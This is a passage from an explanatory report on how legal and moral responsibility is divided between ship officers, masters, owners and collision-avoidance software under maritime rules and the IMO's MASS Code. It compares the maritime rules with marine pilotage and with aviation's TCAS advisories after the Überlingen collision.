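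A company might tell its masters to get permission from the office before going against the program's advice. That instruction would conflict with V/34-1 if a master considered it necessary for safety to ignore the advice. A requirement to justify the decision in writing afterwards is harder to object to, but it can also discourage masters from disagreeing with the program.

Regulation V/34-1 names the master, not the officer of the watch, so a junior officer alone on the bridge at night depends on the master's standing orders for support. The Code also gives her some support, because under it she should not hesitate to take immediate action when safety requires it. V/34-1 protects the master's freedom to decide, but it does not excuse a careless decision, and the master still has to answer for the result.

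Under Britain's *Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, as originally made, if a vessel breaches the collision rules, the owner, the master and anyone responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time are each guilty of an offence, even if there is no collision. The maximum penalty in the Crown Court is two years in prison and a fine. Each of them has a defence if they can show that they took "all reasonable precautions" to avoid committing the offence, which depends largely on what they did beforehand to check the advice. If someone dies, the charge can be far more serious, as it was for the master of the Solong.

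### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

Suppose the program on the northbound cargo ship advises the officer to turn 30 degrees to starboard to avoid the westbound ship. The table shows who would most likely be held responsible in each of the four possible cases.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Usually nobody, unless she neglected the look-out or did not check that the turn was working | The officer if she had no good reason and did nothing else effective; the master and owner may answer too |
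| **The advice is wrong** | The officer if reasonable checks would have revealed the error; the master and owner may answer too | Usually nobody, unless her own manoeuvre was also unsafe |

When the advice is right and the officer follows it, the ships pass safely and nobody has a loss to claim for. She may still have broken Rule 5 if she accepted the turn without looking up, because the duty to keep a look-out does not depend on the outcome. If the westbound ship instead turns unexpectedly and the two collide, investigators will ask whether she was still watching it, because she had a duty to notice when the advice stopped being reasonable.

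Suppose an officer follows the program's advice to turn and hits a fishing boat that the program failed to detect. If the boat was plainly visible, she neglected the look-out, and the recommendation is no defence. If the boat was small, unlit and hidden from the radar by heavy rain, and she had checked the radar and posted a look-out, she has a good argument that she took all reasonable precautions. The checks available to her matter far more than how convincing the advice looked.

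The master may be held responsible if he left the officer with a system she had never learned to use, or if he approved settings that hid small targets. The owner may have to pay for the boat even if no one can prove the officer was at fault, and might then try to recover the money from the system's maker.

Suppose the program rightly advises a turn, but the officer stays on course and the ships collide. If she dismissed the warning without looking, she has probably failed to use an available means of judging the risk. If she considered the turn and rejected it because it would take the ship into shallow water, she used the program properly, since the rules require her to use her aids but not to obey them. Her good reason for rejecting the turn does not justify doing nothing, however, because she still had to keep clear of the westbound ship and could have slowed down.

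**When the advice is wrong and the officer rejects it**, the human check has worked as intended. The officer sees the fishing boat, ignores the proposed turn and reduces speed. However, if her own manoeuvre causes a collision with a third ship, the program's mistake will not excuse hers, because the rules apply to everything she did, not just her decision to reject the advice.

These rules in principle treat following wrong advice and rejecting right advice alike, since either can be negligent, but a company may judge them differently. If an officer rejects a correct recommendation and a collision follows, any log the program keeps will clearly show that she had the right answer on her screen. A collision after she followed a wrong recommendation is easier to describe as an equipment failure.

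A simple calculation shows how this could affect her decisions. Suppose that she and the program disagree, that following the wrong one would cause a collision, and that she expects three times as much blame for rejecting right advice as for following wrong advice. If q is the probability that the program is right, following it carries less expected blame when 1 − q is smaller than 3q, or when q is above 25%. The ship is safer following it only when q is above 50%. Between those two figures, the officer protects herself by taking advice that she believes is probably wrong. The factor of three is only illustrative, but any extra blame for rejecting right advice pushes her towards agreeing.

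### The marine pilot

Ships' masters took advice from marine pilots long before ships had computers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe marine pilots as locally based master mariners. Pilots hold a licence from a pilotage authority, and most in the United States are independent contractors. They add knowledge of one port's currents, shoals and traffic to the master's knowledge of the ship. Many ports require ships to take a pilot.

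According to shipinspection.eu's *What is a pilot's legal status in relation to the master*, the pilot only advises the master about local conditions, while the master keeps full responsibility for navigating and manoeuvring the ship. Ships' logs traditionally describe this arrangement as "to master's orders and pilot's advice".

A ship's pilot normally does more than advise. The pilot directs the ship, telling the helmsman what course to steer and ordering changes to the engine speed, while the person in command checks those orders. A text in an Alaska Legislature file describes the pilot checking that the crew have carried out every course, rudder and engine order, and welcoming the crew's monitoring as a backup.

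American pilots object to the idea that they merely advise. In *Role of the Pilot*, the Pilots' Association for the Bay and River Delaware sets out a 1997 statement by the trustees of the American Pilots' Association. It describes navigation in US pilotage waters as a shared responsibility, in which the compulsory pilot directs the navigation, subject to the master's overall command and ultimate responsibility for safety. State and federal authorities require these pilots to take all reasonable action to prevent ships under their control from operating unsafely. A US pilot may therefore have to refuse a master's wishes, which is hard to square with being only an adviser.

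Pilots have an interest in how people see their role, but the statement fits what happens on the bridge better than the traditional phrase. Quick (2021), in *Master / Pilot Relationship*, points out that most areas of the United States regulate pilotage extensively, yet shipping managers and masters generally do not understand the rules well, and some pilots do not know them as well as they should. If people misunderstand a relationship that the law defines in detail, a line in a software manual is unlikely to make the division of work clear to everyone on a bridge.

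### When the master has to step in

Under the STCW Code, a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety. They must exchange information with the pilot, cooperate closely, and keep an accurate check on the ship's position and movement. An officer who doubts what the pilot is doing must ask the pilot and, if still in doubt, call the master at once and take whatever action is necessary before the master arrives.

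The Code does not specify how sure a master has to be before overruling the pilot. A master who takes over too early may interrupt a sound manoeuvre that looked wrong only because he does not know the current. If he waits until he is certain, the ship may no longer have room to turn.

Suppose a ship is doing 8 knots in a channel, the pilot has missed a turn, and a bank lies 0.4 miles ahead, three minutes away. If asking the pilot takes half a minute and the ship needs a minute and a half to respond to the rudder, the master has one minute to decide. He can use it well if he and the pilot agreed on the turning point beforehand. Otherwise, he may spend the whole minute working out where the ship ought to be.

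The ten-second veto countdown creates the same problem for an officer who has not been following the traffic.

### Who pays when a compulsory pilot is at fault?

British law has treated this question in two opposite ways. Under the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894*, the owner and master were not liable for damage caused by the fault of a qualified pilot in charge of the ship, in a district where the law required one. This makes sense, because the law had forced the pilot on them. But it meant that someone whose quay or boat the ship had damaged could not recover the loss from the shipowner, who probably had far more money than the pilot.

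The *Pilotage Act, 1913* reversed the rule, making the owner or master liable for the damage just as if pilotage were not compulsory. The change was to take effect in 1918 at the latest, but Parliament allowed it to start earlier if Britain needed it to comply with an international convention. Section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987 now preserves the liability of the owner or master when pilotage is compulsory.

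Canada has a similar rule, under which employing a pilot does not exempt the owner or master from liability. According to *Pilotage Law*, a survey by the insurer Gard, a licensed pilot there is personally liable for no more than 1,000 Canadian dollars for damage caused by fault, neglect or lack of skill.

These laws do not mention software, but they weaken one argument an owner might make if a country required ships to carry a collision-avoidance adviser. The owner could object to paying for the mistakes of a system it had no choice about. Britain accepted that argument for pilots in 1894 but had rejected it by 1918. A legislature could still decide differently for software, and the owner might be able to recover some of the money from the maker.

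The Panama Canal is the usual exception to the rule that the master keeps control. Nautical Log's *Navigation under pilotage* (2009), a blog post by a mariner with more than 50 years' experience, describes the canal authority as having complete control of a ship's transit and accepting full responsibility for it. He considers this clearer than the practice elsewhere, where he thinks pilotage authorities want control "without the final responsibility". A blog post is weak evidence for the canal's liability rules, which may limit what the authority has to pay. But the exception shows that the organisation directing a ship's movements can also be responsible for them.

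### Where the comparison with software fails

A pilot and a collision-avoidance program both supply knowledge that the bridge team may lack, and the team has to keep checking their advice. But most of the safeguards around a pilot depend on the pilot being a person.

The officer can question a pilot. If she asks why the ship has not turned yet, the pilot might reply that a ferry is about to leave its berth, and she can look for the ferry. A program may show her its predicted tracks, as AIM does, but it cannot show her a consideration that its designers left out. The STCW Code's instruction to seek clarification therefore helps her much less with a program. If she cannot resolve her doubt in time, she has to act on her own judgement or call the master.

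A pilotage authority examines and licenses pilots, and can stop a bad one from working. Regulators can approve equipment before ships carry it, but they are approving a product, whereas a pilot's licence depends on one person's conduct over a career. A software update can also change how an advisory system behaves on hundreds of ships at once, while a pilot's bad habit endangers only the ships he or she boards.

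Courts can also punish a pilot. The 1996 British regulations apply to any person responsible for the conduct of a vessel, which appears to include a pilot who is directing it. Youde, in *Criminality in the Law of Marine Pilotage*, writes that pilotage laws exist only for public safety. Pilots have reason to be careful because they can lose their livelihood or go to prison, and they are on board if the ship hits something. These risks don't apply to a program, so any such pressure has to fall on the people who design, sell, install and use it.

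The comparison with a pilot holds better for compensation. The British and Canadian rules already make the owner or master liable for damage caused by a pilot's mistake, so the injured party does not depend on the pilot being able to pay. If software replaces the pilot, the authorities lose someone they could discipline, but the owner or master may still be the main source of compensation.

### "The final decision is the master's responsibility"

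Companies selling bridge software tend to leave responsibility with the master, as the phrase "pilot's advice" does. In *The master's responsibility*, Chubb, a seafarer who founded the maritime technology firm Thetius, describes asking sales representatives at trade fairs how their systems apply the COLREGs or what happens if the GPS position is wrong. They tended to give the same answer, almost word for word: "the final decision is the master's responsibility."

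He objects that the master's responsibility has stayed the same while other people have gained influence over the decisions. Offices ashore may approve the route, track its position and call the bridge if the ship strays. He argues that if these offices and the technology companies erode the master's authority, they must be willing to share the responsibility.

Chubb's best example, which involves no software, comes from the Somali piracy crisis. He was on the bridge of a loaded tanker when the captain was asked to save two days by sailing through the high-risk area in the Gulf of Aden without security on board. The captain was told the decision was his, but Chubb understood the conversation to mean that the captain would lose his job at the next port if he refused. The ship changed course. V/34-1 is meant to prevent this kind of pressure, but a captain who fears for his next contract may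 never invoke it.

Seafarers disagree about how much this matters. One master, close to retirement, replied to the article with the old saying "No responsibility without authority", and complained that managers dictate every detail until something goes wrong. Other readers had little sympathy: one wrote that the captain is ultimately responsible however intense the pressure, and another that a person or computer ashore can take away part of a master's authority only if the master allows it. A third doubted that Chubb's argument would be much of a defence in an Admiralty court.

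*AI, Automation and the Human Premium*, an article republished by the Company of Master Mariners of Australia, contains a similar range of views. Kris Vedat, chief executive of the technology vendor SmartSea, says a human must always be accountable and the master "owns the final call", which also suits vendors like his. Steven Jones, who founded the Seafarers Happiness Index, also wants a person to be accountable, because nobody can yet put an algorithm in front of a court of inquiry. But he places accountability on the person "who had the power to override the machine". An officer who has ten seconds to object, or a captain who will lose his job for objecting, formally has that power but has little practical ability to use it.

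The sales phrase is an incomplete description of the law. The STCW Code makes the officer of the watch primarily responsible for navigation during her watch, Rule 2 names the owner alongside the master and crew, and the British regulations can make all three guilty of the same offence. The phrase is also a poor answer to Chubb's question about GPS errors, because the STCW Code requires officers to know the limitations of their equipment, and a buyer who asks about a GPS error is asking about one of those limitations.

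## When does a ship's adviser become a decision-maker under the new international code?

Under the IMO's new code for autonomous ships, an advisory system becomes a decision-maker when it can determine what the ship does without a person intervening. A system that only recommends a turn probably falls outside the code, although some of its definitions are broad enough to include one.

Governments wrote most older ship safety rules with an onboard crew in mind. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships on which software, or people in a remote operations centre, do some of the crew's work. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should", and its effect depends largely on how each flag State applies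 them.

### Where the Code draws the line

Under the Code, a ship becomes a MASS when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. A highly automated ship can still be a conventional ship because, according to the preamble, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS".

Paragraph 4.2 defines equipment as autonomous if it is designed and verified to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. Under paragraph 4.7, a "control action" can be any of the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, so the term includes acquiring and analysing information.

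The Code applies to individual functions, even when people on board handle the others. A fully crewed ship could therefore have collision avoidance as its only autonomous function. It could also change modes during a voyage, with a program that recommends turns near the coast and makes them itself in mid-ocean. The company would have to describe who or what performs each function, who supervises it and when the ship may switch modes. The officer also has to know which mode is on, as the loss of the Manawanui showed.

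Under paragraph 2.1, the Code applies when the flag State's administration considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Two ships with identical software could therefore have different statuses under different flags.

### Could a system that only recommends be caught?

Suppose a program tracks the traffic, calculates which ships pose a danger and recommends a turn, but an officer has to order the turn. On a wide reading of the definitions, the program is already autonomous, because analysing information is a control action and the program does it without human intervention. The preamble supports this reading because it includes technology that augments the crew's work as well as technology that replaces it.

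The chapter on navigation divides it into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution, and allows any one of these to be autonomous without the others. A ship could have autonomous situational awareness while an officer still chose every avoiding turn, which is close to what a collision-avoidance adviser provides. Under another chapter, a stability system should be able to "suggest" a change of speed or course when waves move the ship too much.

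Under the narrow reading, which relies on the word "determine", the officer determines the control action even when a program recommends the turn. If analysing information were enough to make a system autonomous, an ordinary radar that calculates another ship's closest point of approach would qualify. Almost every large cargo ship would then be a MASS, and the preamble's statement about enhanced automation would have no purpose.

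The two chapters also give the wide reading less support than they seem to. The provisions on situational awareness do not cover an adviser, because they apply to a system for remote navigation or to an "autonomous navigation system", which the Code defines as capable of navigating the ship without human intervention. The stability provisions apply to a ship that is already a MASS, so they do not show that an adviser's suggestions are enough to turn a conventional ship into one.

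The table applies both readings to the five settings of the collision-avoidance program in the crossing encounter.

| Setting | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Autonomous, because it acquires information | Not autonomous |
| Warning | Autonomous, because it also analyses information | Not autonomous |
| Recommendation | Autonomous, for the same reason | Not autonomous, because the officer determines the turn |
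| Veto | Autonomous | Autonomous, because the ship turns if the officer does nothing |
| Automatic | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The narrow reading is more convincing, mainly because the wide one would include nearly every ship. Under paragraph 2.1, even an administration that read the definitions widely would probably reach the same outcome. An officer with an adviser can still keep her watch in the usual way, so the administration would have little reason to find the existing rules insufficient.

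That would change if a company used the adviser to take people off the bridge, for example by relying on its alarm to let the officer leave at night. The software would then be replacing a crew function, and the ordinary watchkeeping rules would no longer fit the ship. The same program could fall within the Code with its software unchanged. This agrees with Crossley's test of whether automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control.

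Under this definition, however, equipment is autonomous only if someone designed and verified it to work without intervention. An officer who accepts every recommendation without checking it has in effect handed the decision to the adviser, but on the narrow reading the ship remains conventional because nobody verified the adviser for that use.

The classification matters because a MASS should have its own safety certificate, which requires a risk assessment and tests. Its software should be explainable and auditable, and its systems should keep detailed logs. An adviser outside the Code does not have to meet these standards, even though its advice may be just as hard for an officer to check. A shipowner could still ask for an adviser that meets them.

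Two early articles on the shipping news site gCaptain could mislead owners on this point. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) and *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) both describe the Code in terms of the IMO's four degrees of autonomy, which the adopted text does not contain. The lowest of these degrees includes ordinary decision support.

### What human oversight requires

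Under paragraph 8.7.1, the people managing a MASS, whether on board or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if required.

The master does not have to approve every decision in advance. Under the Code, the master should check that a voyage plan is correct and approve it before the system uses it, but there is no equivalent provision for a turn to avoid a collision. A master can therefore be "in the loop" for the plan, approving it before the system acts, and "on the loop" for the turn, supervising the system and able to intervene.

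Other provisions cover how people take control. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control (paragraph 8.7.4). Software should give them accurate, timely and unambiguous information, show the status of its tasks, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk (paragraph 10.7). The navigation override should be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it controls (paragraph 16.5). If both ran on the same computer, a single fault could disable them.

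An officer can have an immediate override and still lack ample time to act. Suppose that in the crossing encounter the program reaches its limits and alerts the officer six minutes before the closest point of approach, when the ships are about two miles apart. She needs one minute to reach the display, three to understand the traffic, and one to choose and order a turn, and the ship takes two minutes to respond. That is seven minutes in total, so although the override may give her control in a second, the program should have alerted her much earlier. These times are illustrative, and a company would have to measure them on its own ships.

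The Code's provisions on alerts partly address this. A system critical to the ship's operation should raise an alert when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, not only after it has left them. It should also raise no more than one alert for each situation, if practicable, which would help reduce the kind of alarm overload that leads officers to silence ECDIS.

After an accident, investigators should be able to find out what the software did. Under paragraph 9.10, systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations and, where applicable, its automated decisions. Investigators could learn from these data that a program had lost track of a fishing boat, but they might not learn whether the officer had looked at the screen, because the paragraph does not expressly call for a record of that.

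### One master in every mode

Under paragraph 14.2.1, a master is responsible for the safe operation of a MASS at all times and in every mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at a time. Before taking over remotely, a new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

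Much of this wording appears in Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission that also named Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and organisations of shipmasters and seafarers as sponsors. An IMO working group had supported in principle letting one master be responsible for several autonomous ships at once, but nobody had settled the conditions. The sponsors suggested keeping the existing principles of command for now and leaving the idea to a later trial phase.

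The adopted Code allows a remote centre to operate several ships and gives each ship one master at a time, but it sets no limit on how many ships one person may be master of. If two ships needed the same master at once, one would have to wait, however good the displays were.

The status of a remote operator's watch is also unsettled. Remote operators should be at least as qualified as the STCW rules require, but each administration may choose whether to apply the STCW watchkeeping provisions to the remote centre by treating it as an extension of the bridge. According to the IMO's report of the May session, one delegation objected that there was too little experience of remote centres to decide this.

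### Can a person always be prepared to take over?

The Code's most demanding provision is paragraph 8.7.2, under which the people managing a MASS should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

Friedman (2026) analyses a late draft of the code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, published by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore. Friedman sees a contradiction in the draft, asking whether any function can be completely autonomous if people must oversee it. Friedman also found it unclear whether a remote centre had to have human operators or could communicate with the ship automatically.

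The adopted text largely answers both points. A function may be able to work without intervention while a person can still intervene, as in the veto and automatic settings. The Code also defines a remote operator as a qualified person and keeps a human master in every mode. Friedman's doubt holds for a ship that sails with nobody overseeing it, but the Code does not allow for such a ship.

Human attention is a harder problem. People tend to watch a reliable system less closely over time, so an officer with a working override may still be unprepared when the program fails. As a rule about how people should behave, paragraph 8.7.2 requires more than most people could manage night after night.

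It makes more sense as a rule for designing the work. The paragraph begins with how a company divides functions between people and software, and bases the need for prepared people on the limits of operating without them. On this reading, a company should not give a function to the software unless it can show that its officers can take over safely.

Other parts of the Code support this reading. The company should design watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive, and should summarise who does what so that the administration can evaluate their workload. The Code also allows software to supervise other software, so an independent program could look for failures and call the officer when it found one. This would not help if the two programs shared a source of error, as the GPS and autopilot did on the Royal Majesty.

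The Code sets no test for whether people are prepared enough. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee agreed to consider the subject after adoption. The Code therefore took effect before the committee had dealt fully with the behaviour that paragraph 8.7.2 depends on.

### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

The MASS Code ensures that somebody is responsible for operating an autonomous ship, but that person may not have the information, time, authority or means of intervention to do the job. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar da Luz argues that this capability gap describes the danger more precisely than the responsibility gap people often worry about, in which software causes harm and nobody answers for it.

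To have real control, on his account, a master needs information showing whether the system's output is reliable in the current conditions, but not an explanation of every calculation. The master also needs enough time to act and clear lines of authority between the ship, the company and the remote centre. Investigators must be able to establish from the records whether the master could realistically have intervened.

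Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), for example, States must require masters to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore could send a crewless ship to a sinking yacht, but could not fulfil this duty unless the ship had equipment that could get survivors out of the water without a crew.

The Code already includes provisions on time, information, override and rescue equipment, and da Luz draws his four conditions largely from them. But the designers and the company control most of these things, and if they fail to provide them, no provision reduces the master's operational responsibility, which applies at all times.

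The argument is based on the text of the Code, and there are still too few autonomous ships to show how often such a gap occurs. The argument also applies to an officer who has no time to check a program's advice. If the program only recommends, the Code's provisions on time and information probably do not cover her either.

### No rules on liability

The Code covers responsibility for operating a ship, but it does not determine who must pay compensation or face prosecution after an accident. At the May session, one State wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. National law and other treaties still govern compensation and prosecution, and the IMO's Legal Committee has its own work programme on autonomous ships.

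The Code may still influence court cases. da Luz suggests that the way administrations apply it could shape what they and the industry regard as reasonable. If so, a claimant might cite a slow or hard-to-reach override as evidence of negligence. The Code also provides that software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This could help an injured party find out whose software was involved, though it does not make any of those organisations liable.

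Friedman also sees unresolved questions under UNCLOS. A ship's sensors might gather information in a coastal State's waters without anyone intending it, which could put the ship's right of innocent passage at risk. UNCLOS defines marine pollution as something humans cause, so a spill caused by an autonomous system might not count as pollution. The pollution concern seems less serious, because people still build the ship and send it to sea, and States have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels.

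### The timetable to a mandatory code

The IMO plans to replace the present Code with a mandatory one. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on it will start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations at the May session called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee's working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to revisit that date.

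Before then, governments and companies are supposed to try out the Code in an experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time to plan this phase in May, so the committee left the task to its next session, MSC 112, in December 2026. According to the draft instructions, the working group at that session will develop a framework for the phase, a reporting template, and specifications for a data repository. The instructions also cover the postponed Saudi paper on human-automation interaction.

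The value of the phase will depend on what ships report. Da Luz argues that, besides counting voyages without casualties, it should test attempts to override the system under time pressure, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, and software updates that change who does what. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine voyages because they show when a master can no longer use their authority. But they are also harder to report, and some delegations have already asked for a process that is not too burdensome.

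If only ships under the Code take part, the phase will also provide no evidence about advisers on conventional ships, which are far more common.

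## How do aviation and rail divide authority between adviser and operator?

A ship's officer may reject a collision-avoidance program's advice if she has a good reason. Airline pilots who receive similar advice normally have to follow it within seconds, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Train drivers can ignore a screen that suggests a speed, but another system will brake the train whether or not they agree.

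### How TCAS keeps two aircraft apart

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, measures their distance by how long each reply takes, and reads their altitude from the reply. It then estimates the time until the closest point of approach.

TCAS gives two types of alert, according to *Use of TCAS*, guidance from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas. A traffic advisory helps the pilots find the other aircraft by eye and prepares them for a possible resolution advisory, which recommends an avoiding manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is always vertical, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off".

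If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advice. When one selects a climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes. The collision-avoidance program in the Chalmers ship trial had no such link and advised two ships to turn towards the same side.

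The standard response to a "climb" or "descend" advisory is to start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute about three seconds later. If the advisories came 35 seconds before two aircraft at the same height would meet, each would move about 700 feet and they would pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one moved against its advisory at the same rate, they would still be at the same height when they met.

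### The collision at Überlingen

This happened on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was heading for Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders, radar and radio.

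A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while also using a neighbouring workstation to guide a third towards landing. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. He did not know that technicians' work on the radar system had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert 128 seconds before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

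Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They began descending just as TCAS issued its resolution advisories, "descend" for the Boeing and "climb" for the Tupolev.

The Boeing's captain followed his TCAS advisory. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and reported traffic on their right, although the Boeing was approaching from their left. He saw the Tupolev descending and went back to the third aircraft.

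The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not notice the message, which was partly garbled and partly coincided with a call at his other workstation. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS strengthened the Tupolev's advisory to "increase climb", and the copilot pointed this out too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

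By then, both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would probably have passed several hundred feet apart. The controller's instruction came too late to ensure the required separation, but it might still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

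The BFU listed the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory and the controller's late response as immediate causes. In fairness to the crew, their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and their simulators could not reproduce TCAS. The BFU also found the international rules unclear, incomplete and partly contradictory.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, most of the criticism fell on Skyguide, the Swiss company that provided air traffic control. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

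### When "advisory" means "obey"

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, revised its procedures in 2003 to give the advisory priority. Pilots must also never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, also describes a duty to respond immediately, even against a controller's instructions.

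Pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and RASG-PA notes that warnings of wind shear or of approaching ground take precedence. The rules therefore leave pilots some judgement, but only about a few dangers that TCAS does not fully take into account. Pilots may not disregard an advisory because they think the controller has a better plan.

Under ICAO's procedures, once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre directly affects.

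This handover depends largely on a radio call, which took 23 seconds at Überlingen and did not get through. The BFU recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), gives pilots the reply "Unable, TCAS RA" for when a controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory.

The rule works partly because TCAS has a narrow job. It only has to find a vertical maneuver that avoids a collision less than a minute away, and following an unnecessary advisory usually moves the aircraft only a few hundred feet up or down. In a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace, TCAS issued resolution advisories in 1,084 encounters, none involving more than two aircraft.

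Following the advice also keeps the two aircraft coordinated in a way the pilot cannot see from the cockpit. A climb may look wrong to the crew but be safe because the other aircraft has received the opposite advice. A pilot who substitutes a different manoeuvre, even a sensible one, breaks that coordination.

A ship's adviser meets few of these conditions. It may have to deal with shallow water on one side and several ships at once, which may carry a different program or none. An officer usually has minutes to compare its advice with what she can see. If the IMO required her to obey it in the same way, she would have to follow uncoordinated advice in situations the designers may never have tested.

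### How often do pilots comply?

A clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used that year of European radar data to check how pilots responded to 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could judge the response to all but 144.

By their stricter method, pilots were correctly following only 38% of these advisories after eight seconds, and were flying in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The second figure in particular probably exaggerates the problem. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute when it receives a "climb" advisory will only just have stopped descending after eight seconds, even if its pilot responds exactly as the standard assumes. It needs about 11 seconds to reach the required rate of climb.

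The other method allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration. By this method, 55% of pilots were following correctly after eight seconds, and another 31% were manoeuvring in the right direction but too weakly. The remaining 14% or so did not respond, went the wrong way or overreacted. However, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 33% by either method.

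Pilots may not have followed some advisories because they could see the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL (the European air traffic organisation) and IATA (the airline association) surveyed 3,800 pilots, who had not followed 15% of advisories, most commonly because they could see the traffic. But in the radar study, compliance was poor even above 29,000 feet, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to see in time. Pilots there followed only four of 28 "climb" advisories by the stricter method. The study did not examine their reasons.

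Lack of practice may be another explanation. The radar data included 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Most pilots have to learn the response in a simulator and may never use it in an emergency. ECDIS alarms have the opposite problem because they sound all the time.

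Airbus designed the autopilot on the A380 and A350 to fly resolution advisories, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50skyshades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*. When the autopilot is on, the pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot to fly by hand. IFALPA and IFATCA advise crews with this equipment to leave the autopilot connected.

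The pilots have then gone from in the loop to on the loop. They have lost little authority over the decision, because the rules already required them to follow the advisory. Their main loss is the manual task, which many of them were doing too slowly.

Airbus also describes a function that reduces resolution advisories in busy airspace. About 65% of the advisories in the radar study were "level off" advisories, which typically occur when an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude fast while another is flying at the next level. Slowing the climb earlier can avoid the alert, so pilots have fewer unnecessary alerts to dismiss.

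### Advice that air traffic controllers may reject

Air traffic controllers also have advisory systems, but no general duty to obey them. A short-term conflict alert warns that two aircraft may soon come too close, and the controller works out a solution. Other tools predict conflicts further ahead, and some suggest a new altitude, heading or speed. The controller can reject the suggestion and remains responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

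Controllers usually have more time than pilots responding to TCAS, and they have more to consider. An instruction that solves one conflict may create another with an aircraft that neither crew can see. Controllers may also know that a pilot has asked to avoid a storm, a request the software may not take into account.

Controllers may not leave less room between aircraft because the aircraft carry TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, cites ICAO's rule that controllers use the same procedures for aircraft with and without such equipment. Their job is to keep aircraft separated, with TCAS as a backup if separation fails.

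The Überlingen collision shows that an alert can fail when nobody on duty can respond to it. The audible alert in Zurich went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The Karlsruhe alert came early enough and reached somebody who understood it, but he had no authority over the two aircraft and no working phone line to the controller who did. The BFU recommended that the alarm continue until the controller acknowledges it, and that the workstation show when the alert is unavailable.

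### EASA's levels of AI

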